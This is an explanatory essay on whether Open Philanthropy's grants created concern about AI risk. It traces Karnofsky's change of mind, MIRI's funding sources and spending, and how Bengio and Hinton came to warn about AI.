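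He did not feel qualified to judge the Institute's claims about AI, so he looked at who endorsed them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, and he took this as a sign that the experts had good counterarguments which they hadn't bothered to write down. In May 2011, he debated the question with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder (GiveWell, 2011). Tallinn cited an endorsement from Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told a conference that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them to admit he was right.

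A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the organization. The Institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent machine "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that it had succeeded and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone switched the machine on, which made him more pessimistic on this point than the people he was criticizing. The goals might contain a subtle mistake, or the machine's picture of the world might be wrong, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

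His second objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer design, which he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the two steps, and that nearly all existing software stopped after displaying its answer. Such a tool would have no desires and no reason to trick anyone. He thought it could be extremely useful, perhaps even for solving the problem of Friendly goals. He also thought the Institute was making the world more dangerous by encouraging people to build agents.

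He also thought the Institute's picture of the future was far too specific, because ordinary software might change the world so much before a superintelligence arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

The rest of the critique was about competence. The Institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this argument, and noted that the Institute's leading figures did too. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the Institute's mission better than donating.

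Muehlhauser, who was then running the Institute, read a draft of the critique and conceded that its complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky found this argument vague. After the critique appeared, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied that tool AIs would have their own dangers, and that comparing such designs was part of the research they were proposing.

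Tool AI has aged badly as a prediction, because developers now routinely turn language models, first trained to predict text, into agents that act on their own. But the critique is valuable evidence about the funder. By 2012 its future leader had heard the case for five years from people who wanted his endorsement, and he was advising donors not to give.

### How he changed his mind

Karnofsky described his reversal four years later in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). The change began after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He had expected their colleagues to have strong objections to the Institute's ideas. Most turned out to be uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reason for dismissing it.

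Karnofsky was not yet convinced by the ranking argument. In January 2014, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser questioned him in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2014) transcribed, and Yudkowsky complained that he could not find Karnofsky's views on existential risk anywhere. Karnofsky said that he preferred to think about global catastrophes in general. Bostrom's arithmetic depends on a sharp line between those and the ones that end humanity's future, but Karnofsky considered such a line too precise to be important.

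That month Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation of AI risk. By June, Karnofsky guessed that the lack of work on the problem came from neglect, and he hoped to make it a priority if he was right.

The biggest change came with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message very similar to what the Institute had been saying for years with little success. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, it got a good deal of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing. None of the AI researchers he read used an argument like his own about tools and agents, so he stopped believing that this argument explained their earlier silence. Reports from the January 2015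 conference in Puerto Rico settled the matter for him.

He named some other influences. Learning about deep learning and reinforcement learning persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might struggle to see how such systems reached their answers. The Institute had fixed some of the faults he had listed. Shulman's careful reasoning impressed him, as did finding that the people most worried about AI usually claimed probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, rather than infinitesimal ones.

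Karnofsky also raised the possibility that his views had changed because his circle of friends had. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Karnofsky judged his friends' influence to be real but relatively minor. It could have been larger, since people are poor judges of how much their friends affect them.

He wrote the account from memory, when he was about to give away a lot of money based on it. But his posts from 2010 and 2012 and his statement from June 2014 show the same sequence as it happened, including his skepticism.

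The arguments had changed very little between 2012 and 2015. Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he learned that respectable people took them seriously and that the people who didn't had no strong rebuttal. This is a sensible way to judge a subject outside one's expertise, but it means his conversion adds little independent support for the arguments. He was responding to Bostrom, Russell and the Institute, so he does not belong with them in a count of people who reached the view separately.

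### The first grants

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he wasn't sure Open Philanthropy should pay to reduce it. Musk had just pledged $10 million, so the cause might no longer need help. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Musk's pledge was about five times what these two organizations, the best known in the field, together spent in a year.

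Open Philanthropy studied the proposals that researchers had sent to the Future of Life Institute, which was distributing Musk's money, and then added about $1.2 million of its own, roughly an eighth of Musk's pledge. It next hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. Over the same months, Karnofsky significantly changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world, and in 2016 he argued publicly that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist.

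Larger sums followed. Karnofsky told an audience in June 2017 that 2016 was the first year Open Philanthropy had given at a high level, with more than $100 million in total going to causes other than GiveWell's top charities (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its AI grants that year included the one that started Russell's center at Berkeley and $500,000 to MIRI, which it gave despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

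So the belief came before the money at each step. But the Institute knew in 2012 that GiveWell might one day recommend it, and it later corrected some of the failings Karnofsky had complained about. Muehlhauser said that reforms were already under way, so the hope of a grant may have had little to do with it. Any effect it did have was on how the Institute was managed, and there is no sign that anyone there became more worried about AI to please GiveWell.

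### Muehlhauser and Moskovitz

In 2015 Muehlhauser moved from MIRI to the funder's side, taking a research job at GiveWell that became a job at Open Philanthropy. He later led a team there that recommends grants on AI governance and policy. He has written that, on his own reading of the arguments, he has thought since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He is less sure when he gives weight to the opinions of other thoughtful people. The 2010 date comes from his memory, but it can't be far wrong, since by 2012 he was running an organization devoted to the problem.

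Muehlhauser was convinced of AI risk five years before Open Philanthropy paid him anything, which makes him an excellent counterexample to the claim that its funding created such convictions. He is an equally good example of selection, because Open Philanthropy hired someone who already held the conviction and gave him a say in who else received money.

The donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, seem to have come to the subject through Karnofsky. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving, and joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Moskovitz responded that he was grateful he and Tuna had met Karnofsky when they did. He wrote that their giving would otherwise have looked very different, particularly in areas such as farm animal welfare and AI, which other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned.

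He also thanked Daniela Amodei, now the president of Anthropic, for getting Karnofsky to San Francisco for their first meeting. She and Karnofsky later married, and when he left he said that his marriage was one reason to be clear about his role in funding decisions. Critics have good reason to ask how that tie affected later grants, but it does not explain well what he came to believe in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed.

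Moskovitz's remark was a farewell compliment, and those tend to be generous. But it fits what Karnofsky wrote in 2016, that Open Philanthropy was designed to give a few key people major weight in choosing its causes.

### What follows from the order of events

Vassar, Shulman, Bostrom, Russell and the Institute's staff helped persuade Karnofsky, and none of them had received an AI grant from Open Philanthropy at the time. The creation claim gets the direction of influence backward for this group. The ranking claim also fails for those who, like Salamon, had already argued that AI was the best use of a donor's money.

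We can infer much less from the order of events about people who arrived after 2015. In the document explaining his change of mind, Karnofsky also wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is to support people who deeply share his values and help their communities grow. He thought the effective altruism community was the most likely place to find them, and Open Philanthropy had begun looking for grants that would expand it, with Beckstead in charge. The people who had persuaded the funder largely belonged to that community. When a student joined it in 2018, AI risk was already an established priority with paid jobs, and the funder's money may well have been part of why she came to believe in it.

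Grants can also persuade people who never receive one. Karnofsky had doubted the Institute for years because nobody impressive endorsed it, and many other sensible people also judge by endorsements. Once a careful, well-known funder had backed Russell's center, those people had an endorsement to rely on. Anyone who took AI more seriously for that reason would have been influenced by the funder without receiving its money.

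The funding could also easily have gone another way. If Moskovitz and Tuna had hired a different adviser, Bostrom and Yudkowsky would still have held the same beliefs, and Musk would probably still have pledged his $10 million, but the hundreds of millions that came later might have gone to other causes. Even under Berger, who worked in the same office, the program in 2015 would probably have been smaller, given his early doubts about the AI work.

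## How separate has the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's money been?

MIRI was 15 years old when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, so it looks like a strong example of concern about AI that did not need Open Philanthropy's money. Its donor base was largely separate until 2016. Over the next five years, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly half of MIRI's income. MIRI's funding became mostly separate again in 2021, when cryptocurrency investors took over, but Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026.

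The income figures below come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which start in 2010, and from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*. Open Philanthropy often awarded a grant in one year and paid it over two or three, so the last two columns show its money both by year awarded and by year paid.

| Period | MIRI's income | From Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz, by year of award | By estimated year of payment |
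|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | $8.0M | $0 | $0 |
| 2016–2020 | $26.6M | $14.8M (55%) | $10.9M (41%) |
| 2021–2025 | $35.4M | $0 | $3.9M (11%) |
| Early 2026, two large gifts only | $12.9M | $10.0M (78%) | $10.0M (78%) |

The payment column splits the largest grant, $7,703,750 for two years, equally between 2020 and 2021, which is a guess. Open Philanthropy awarded the grant in early 2020, but all the gifts and grants that MIRI recorded that year came to only $7,629,217, so some of the grant must have counted as income for 2021. Open Philanthropy's true share for 2016–2020 is therefore probably closer to 41% than to 55%.

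Since 2010, the total is $24.8 million out of about $83 million, or 30%. For 2021–2025 and the 2026 gifts combined, the share is 21% by award and 29% by payment.

### Donors before 2016

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The largest early donor was probably the Thiel Foundation, funded by the investor Peter Thiel. In November 2021, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed total donations of $1,627,000 from the foundation and $1,085,447 from Jaan Tallinn.

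These totals are undated, but they limit how much MIRI could have relied on the two men. MIRI received $6.6 million in gifts and grants from 2010 to 2015. Even if all of Thiel's and Tallinn's money had arrived in those six years, other donors would have given at least $3.9 million, or 59%. Some of Thiel's money may have come earlier and some of Tallinn's later, so the other donors probably gave more than that.

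Many of them were individuals with money from technology. Loren Merritt, who developed a widely used video compression library, has given $750,000. MIRI reported in April 2026 that Edwin Evans had given $639,196 and Blake Borgeson $510,492. Evans and Borgeson sit on MIRI's board, so they are not typical supporters, but the tax filings show no pay for either.

Donors like these are harder for critics to explain than grantees, because donors lose money by believing that AI is dangerous, while grantees have a salary as a reason to say so. MIRI may well have persuaded most of its donors itself, so they are weak evidence that people reached this view independently, but Open Philanthropy's money cannot explain why they hold it.

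The institute's donors also seem to have paid little attention to Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy. Donations rose from $664,211 in 2011 to $1,006,055 in 2012, the year he advised people not to give to the institute, and reached $1,329,419 in 2013. His critique may have discouraged some gifts, but not enough to stop the growth.

### How Open Philanthropy became the largest donor

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It first asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review some of MIRI's recent work. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI program, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI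 had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not the research was good.

Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead, about 21% of MIRI's income that year. This first grant was partly a reward for a conviction that MIRI had already held for 15 years. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of its early work on giving AI the right values, which it had discussed in depth since 2001.

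In October 2017, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says the main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Most of Open Philanthropy's other advisers remained skeptical, but Open Philanthropy now aimed to fund about half of MIRI's budget.

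It also gave $150,000 for a program to retrain people for AI safety work. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, an amount that Open Philanthropy based on the combined judgments of a committee, and the same committee set the size of the 2020 grant. The sum is:

$500,000 + $3,750,000 + $150,000 + $2,652,500 + $7,703,750 = $14,756,250

When it announced the last of these grants, MIRI (2020) estimated that Open Philanthropy would cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. This figure combines the new grant with about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, for a total of $8.76 million, or $4.38 million a year. The estimate was accurate, since MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020 and $6.8 million in 2021, and $8.76 million is 60% of that total.

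Open Philanthropy's money made up 60% of MIRI's budget for those two years but only 26% of its income, which a windfall in 2021 raised to $33.4 million. The budget figure seems the better guide to how dependent MIRI was in early 2020, because nobody there could have known about the windfall.

MIRI would almost certainly have survived without Open Philanthropy. Its income from other sources from 2016 to 2020 was between $11.8 million and $15.7 million, depending on how we count the last grant. That is $2.4 million to $3.1 million a year, compared with $1.7 million in 2015. Some donors might have given more if Open Philanthropy hadn't funded MIRI, and others may have given only because its grants reassured them. Either way, MIRI would probably have grown, but to about half the size it reached.

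### Cryptocurrency investors take over

In May 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI tokens, which it sold for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of this each year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million starting in 2025. Vitalik Buterin gave 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, the day before MIRI published *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Together, the two gifts made up 78% of MIRI's 2021 income.

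MIRI then funded itself mainly from its savings. Gifts and grants fell to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024, while MIRI spent between $5.3 million and $6.9 million a year. Its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025.

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. About 350 people gave $1,802,437, and more than half of them were new donors. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of that, bringing the total to $3.4 million. In January another donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Moskovitz's $10 million came shortly afterward, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

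MIRI's two main sources of money, cryptocurrency donors and Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz, have given almost the same amount. The anonymous investor behind the 2021 gift had already given $1.01 million in 2017. Buterin has given $5.4 million in all, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems, has given $773,137. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists another Ethereum investor who gave in 2026, apparently the source of the $2.9 million. These gifts, including the one in 2021, total $25.7 million, while MIRI's own figures for Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz total $25.9 million.

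MIRI had a large separate source of money after 2020, but nearly two thirds of it came from one anonymous donor, so nobody outside MIRI can check who persuaded that person. MIRI called the donor a long-time supporter, which makes a hidden connection to Open Philanthropy unlikely.

### What the $25.9 million includes

In April 2026 MIRI credited Open Philanthropy with $15,925,143. Adding Moskovitz's $10 million gives $25,925,143. But some of this was not for MIRI's own work, and some probably did not come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

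The November 2021 list credited Open Philanthropy with $14,758,050, just $1,800 more than the five grants above. The figure then rose by $1,167,093, which looks like new support. The likely explanation is AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI and has worked from within MIRI. Open Philanthropy made five grants for its general support:

$32,000 + $100,000 + $50,000 + $364,893 + $620,000 = $1,166,893

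That is within $200 of the increase. Open Philanthropy sent at least two of these grants through MIRI, and the first three date from before 2021, so MIRI seems to have gone back and added them to its total. MIRI does not explain the change, but a match this close would be a surprising coincidence. If MIRI did add these grants, Open Philanthropy has made no grant for MIRI's own work since 2020.

The other correction concerns Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI first announced that he was providing $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. It later added that Open Philanthropy had abandoned the partnership and that other funders had paid instead. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a grant of $6,243,750, which is $1.46 million less than the total, so Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation apparently did not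 fill the gap.

Subtracting both amounts leaves about $23.3 million from the couple's fortune for MIRI itself.

Some of Open Philanthropy's money could also have reached MIRI through other organizations. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism managed in 2020, has given MIRI $788,994, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, has given it $1,101,000. Open Philanthropy has funded BERI, but often for particular projects, including two grants that were not meant for MIRI. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $70,000 for a competition to build AI systems that learn from human feedback in the video game Minecraft, and its *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists $450,000 that BERI passed on to that center.

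These routes make little difference. If all the money from both organizations had originally come from Open Philanthropy, which is surely an overestimate, that would add $1.9 million to Open Philanthropy's total and raise its share of MIRI's income since 2010 from 30% to 32%.

### Is Moskovitz's gift the funder's money?

MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name for the $10 million and did not mention Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. Whether the gift counts as separate from Open Philanthropy's funding depends on what the critic objects to.

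Many critics object that one fortune pays for so much of the worry about AI. For them the gift should count because it came from that fortune, and MIRI can hire the same people with the money whichever account it came from. MIRI now fails the test of financial independence. It will also find it hard to dismiss the gift as small, since $10 million would cover almost 16 months of spending at its 2025 rate.

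A critic who is more worried about Coefficient Giving's staff and ranking of causes has less reason to count Moskovitz's gift. The staff may have played no part in the decision. They had apparently gone more than five years without recommending a grant for MIRI's own work, so the gift could suggest that Moskovitz disagrees with them about MIRI. But one donation is weak evidence of disagreement, since he may just have wanted to keep it separate from the grantmaker.

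Moskovitz's $10 million gift is also easy to miss because MIRI's list of donors who have given at least $500,000 leaves him out, though it includes the Ethereum investor from 2026. The list puts the anonymous investor first and Open Philanthropy second. Adding Moskovitz's gift to Open Philanthropy's total would have put Open Philanthropy first.

Whoever we credit with the money, it came too late to explain anything MIRI believed before 2026.

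### Did MIRI's views follow its income?

MIRI's main source of money has changed several times, but its belief in the danger of AI has not. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, it described the group as giving an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents. It listed this as a reason for the grant, because it wanted a variety of views in the field. MIRI's leaders were still saying much the same after the grants stopped.

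MIRI's research plans may have moved toward Open Philanthropy's preferences. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the value of MIRI's highly theoretical work, and Open Philanthropy thought safety research should stay close to machine learning. In May 2016, a few months before the first grant, MIRI announced a second research program, focused on machine learning. The hope of a grant could have been one of its reasons. But MIRI won the much larger 2017 grant with its work on logical induction, which came from the older theoretical program. Open Philanthropy seems to have moved toward MIRI's position at least as much as the reverse.

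The biggest change came around 2023, when MIRI's leaders began calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI and MIRI moved its money from research to persuading the public and policymakers. The figures for the first two years are from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024), and the rest are from the 2025 audit.

| Year | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.6M | $0.2M |
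| 2023 | $5.1M | $0.9M |
| 2024 | $3.2M | $1.8M |
| 2025 | $1.8M | $3.8M |

MIRI's spending on advertising rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025. The table understates the change, because the research was different too. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes its 2024 research as being about regulation and policy, including a paper on how to verify international agreements about AI development.

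Open Philanthropy's money doesn't explain this turn well. Its last grant for MIRI's own work had probably run out by the end of 2021, and Moskovitz's gift came about three years after the turn began. MIRI wasn't obviously following other donors either, since it held no fundraisers between 2019 and December 2025 and received less in 2024 than in any year since 2010. A more likely cause is that AI was improving quickly while MIRI's research had not solved the problem.

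MIRI's savings from 2021 may still have made the turn easier, because they allowed it to change direction without first raising money to do so. An organization that needed Open Philanthropy for 60% of its budget might have been slower to demand something Open Philanthropy did not support. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had complained that MIRI communicated undiplomatically and said it expected to raise some of its concerns with MIRI's staff. But MIRI's quieter years began in 2013, when it made technical research its main activity, so Open Philanthropy did not cause them.

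A critic could also point to the income of MIRI's staff. The tax filings list Yudkowsky's pay as $188,233 in 2022 and $599,970 in 2024. Such a salary is a reason to keep believing that the work is important, but it doesn't explain why he started believing it two decades earlier. He also received it in years when MIRI was funded largely by money from cryptocurrency.

Open Philanthropy's clearest effect was on the number of people MIRI could employ. MIRI spent about $0.9 million on salaries in 2016 and $4.1 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy said it made the first grant partly because it might increase the supply of technical people interested in the risk. Some of the people MIRI hired in those years had probably worried about AI since reading Yudkowsky as students, and the grants let them work on it for a living. Others may have become convinced only after a job or a summer program brought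 them to Berkeley, and for them the claim that funding created their convictions could be partly right. MIRI's accounts don't record what these people believed before they came.

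## Did Bengio, Hinton and other AI researchers reach their views independently?

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are good examples for the independence reply because they helped invent the technology they now fear. They and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. In deep learning, a network of simple units learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Nearly all of today's AI uses this method. Bengio and Hinton both began to warn in the first half of 2023 that AI could wipe out humanity.

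Bengio and Hinton both had secure reputations, and their warnings about AI risk called their life's work into question, so they are unlikely to have been motivated by money. But Open Philanthropy had begun funding safety research in Bengio's lab in 2017, and it had funded one of the people who urged Hinton to go public.

Bengio and Hinton each already had some reason to think that people might be unable to control a superhuman machine. In 2023, such a machine suddenly seemed close to them. Open Philanthropy had very little to do with that change, though it may have influenced their earlier concern about control, at least for Bengio.

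### Bengio's account of 2023

Within months of changing his mind, Bengio described the change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of a research career that began in 1986, he had not thought about how people might misuse his work, because the results seemed so far from human ability. In an interview for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he said he had first come across the idea that AI might threaten humanity about ten years earlier.

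In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He understood Russell's argument that a machine's behavior could diverge from what people intend, but did not connect it with his own career. He still thought AI research was on a good path and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

He set the danger aside for reasons common in the field. Human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away, and society would benefit greatly long before it arrived. It would also probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safeguards for it yet.

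When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. The system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it usually produced at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly better at the slow, deliberate thinking he had spent years trying to add to deep learning.

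Bengio had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning would need ingredients that deep learning lacked. Yet GPT-4 seemed to have closed much of that gap, probably mainly through more computing power, longer training and better data. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the rest. He concluded that human-level AI could not be very far off, and cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

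Bengio told Obsolete that his view followed simply from two points. Russell's book had shown him that making AI safe was not easy, and now such AI might arrive in five years. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. As he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio's account is better evidence than most conversion stories because he wrote it soon after the events and it is unflattering. He admits that he had been ignoring the risks of AI because people want to believe that their work is good. Before 2023, all his incentives favored staying calm about those risks.

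It also separates the part of his belief that Open Philanthropy could have influenced from the part it could not. Trying ChatGPT required no grant. But his doubts about control came partly from Russell, and Open Philanthropy's support for Russell's center may have made it easier to write and promote the book. Open Philanthropy had also supported many of the people who wrote the safety research that Bengio read in 2023, and without them he would probably have found less to read.

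### Did the 2017 grant prepare the ground?

In July 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila, for research on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio and his collaborators at the Université de Montréal received $1.6 million of this. The other $800,000 went to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University.

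Open Philanthropy described the lab as already fairly well funded. Bengio said that $400,000 a year was the most he could use productively on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy gave him that amount. He could choose his projects, but Open Philanthropy would probably not renew its support in 2020 if he spent half or more of the grant on work it did not find promising.

Open Philanthropy was as interested in the lab's people as in its research. It understood that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time with Bengio before moving on, and it wanted more of them to know about AI risk. It expected him to encourage his lab to join the AI safety community. Its staff planned to visit Montreal, and to speak with him after six months and then every year.

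One reading is that Open Philanthropy failed to persuade Bengio. He had its funding and was due to hear from its staff every year, and he read Russell's book in 2019, but he still regarded the danger as remote until ChatGPT appeared, more than five years after the grant. In the Obsolete interview, recorded in 2023, he guessed that even five years earlier, about a year into the grant, he might have dismissed the problem by saying that we would just build machines to do what we want.

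The other reading is that the grant prepared Bengio to change his mind. Many researchers used ChatGPT without concluding that it might lead to extinction, so something had made Bengio more receptive than they were. A lab with a safety program gave him students and colleagues who knew the arguments and could explain them once he wanted to listen.

Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it had found "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own. If he agreed with the funder before it paid him, the money did not create the agreement. A critic could still take the sentence as proof that he already shared the funder's views and that his alarm in 2023 was nothing new. The phrase may also mean little, since "AI safety" covers ordinary work on reliable software as well as the prevention of extinction, and a funder explaining a grant has every reason to stress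 what it shares with the recipient.

Other influences may have prepared Bengio. One observer in 2017, who remembered him as dismissive about three years earlier, attributed the change to a conference that the Future of Life Institute had held that year. This is hearsay, but if it is right, his views had begun to change before the grant.

David Krueger is the best documented influence on Bengio inside the lab. Bengio supervised his master's degree, and Krueger stayed in Montreal for a doctorate under another professor. Bengio recalls that Krueger was very worried about AI risk throughout those years, but that he didn't pay much attention to it himself. Krueger's concern dates back to about a decade before 2023, so he probably brought it to the lab before Open Philanthropy had any AI program. Bengio later thanked him in the essay about his change of mind.

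Krueger later became a grantee. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists him, by then at the University of Cambridge, among 24 academics who shared $16,604,737. Like Muehlhauser, he is evidence that Open Philanthropy selected people who already held these convictions, and against the claim that its funding created them.

The first reading explains the timing of Bengio's change much better, because he changed his mind within months of ChatGPT's release, after years in which money, a student and a book had not persuaded him. The second is probably right that he would have reacted more slowly if he had never met the arguments. But the grant was one of several ways he met them, and it was not the earliest. It also funded people who took other paths, including Pineau, who went on to lead AI research at Meta, where LeCun was the chief AI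 scientist.

Open Philanthropy's later funding cannot have caused the change. In 2024, the organization recommended another $2 million over two years for safety research at Mila. It has also paid $50,000 for a workshop there on human-level AI.

### Who pays for LawZero?

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. A Scientist AI would only estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own, whereas companies mostly train their systems to pursue goals and act in the world. People could use it to check what other AI systems propose to do, or to speed up research.

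Waters (2025) reported in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* that LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. In August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant that brought its total funding to more than $35 million.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would together provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, or about $210 million at 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar. That is six times everything LawZero had raised by August 2025. According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada. LawZero has said that its nonprofit structure insulates it from market and government pressure, but that insulation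 will be harder to maintain if governments supply most of its budget.

Bengio has therefore not been financially independent of the funder since 2017, though its share of LawZero's funding should become small if the two governments pay in full. These donors could still influence what he believes from here on, but if they do, they are not simply paying for alarm. In January 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman 2026) reported that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" thanks to his research at LawZero. An organization selling a solution has reason to be hopeful about it, but that incentive differs from the one in the funding claim, which is to exaggerate the danger.

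### Hinton on digital and analog computation

Hinton left Google in early May 2023, aged 75. His alarm had grown out of a technical project to run large language models on about 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts.

*Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), outlines the idea as Hinton presented it at the university that month. The same program can run on physically different digital computers, but this requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy because every machine must behave in exactly the same way. A computer that learns could do without that precision, using low-power analog circuits and adapting to the quirks of its own hardware as a brain does.

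The saving has a drawback, because connection strengths that suit one analog device are useless on another, so the knowledge is lost when the device dies. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls this kind of computation mortal. Knowledge can pass from an old device to a new one only if the new one learns to imitate the old one's outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which is slow and painful.

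Digital copies can share what they learn directly. Suppose that 10,000 copies of a model start with the same connection strengths, or weights, which we can write as *w*. Each copy reads different data and calculates a gradient *g*, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce its errors. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same update:

*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₀,₀₀₀) / 10,000

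Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Afterward the copies are still identical, and each has learned from all 10,000 sets of data after reading only one.

People have to share information through language, and Bengio puts the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits, which a person would need about 13,000 years to read aloud at that rate. Identical copies of a model can exchange information on that scale in seconds.

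Hinton had assumed for 50 years that computers would improve as they became more like brains. But when he made his own system more brainlike, it used less power and performed worse, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023). In early 2023 he decided that digital intelligence might be the better kind.

In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), Hinton named two other things that had influenced his views. A year or two earlier, he had found that PaLM, Google's large language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He had long used this as a test of whether a machine really understood anything. He had also noticed that chatbots held thousands of times as many facts as any person knows, with only about a trillion connections compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain. He took this as a sign that they were better at getting information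 into each connection.

That last inference is the weakest. A chatbot's broader knowledge may come from training on far more text than anyone could read, and people still learn many things from far fewer examples. The argument about sharing is stronger because it depends only on digital copies being identical. Neither argument shows that a more intelligent machine would be dangerous.

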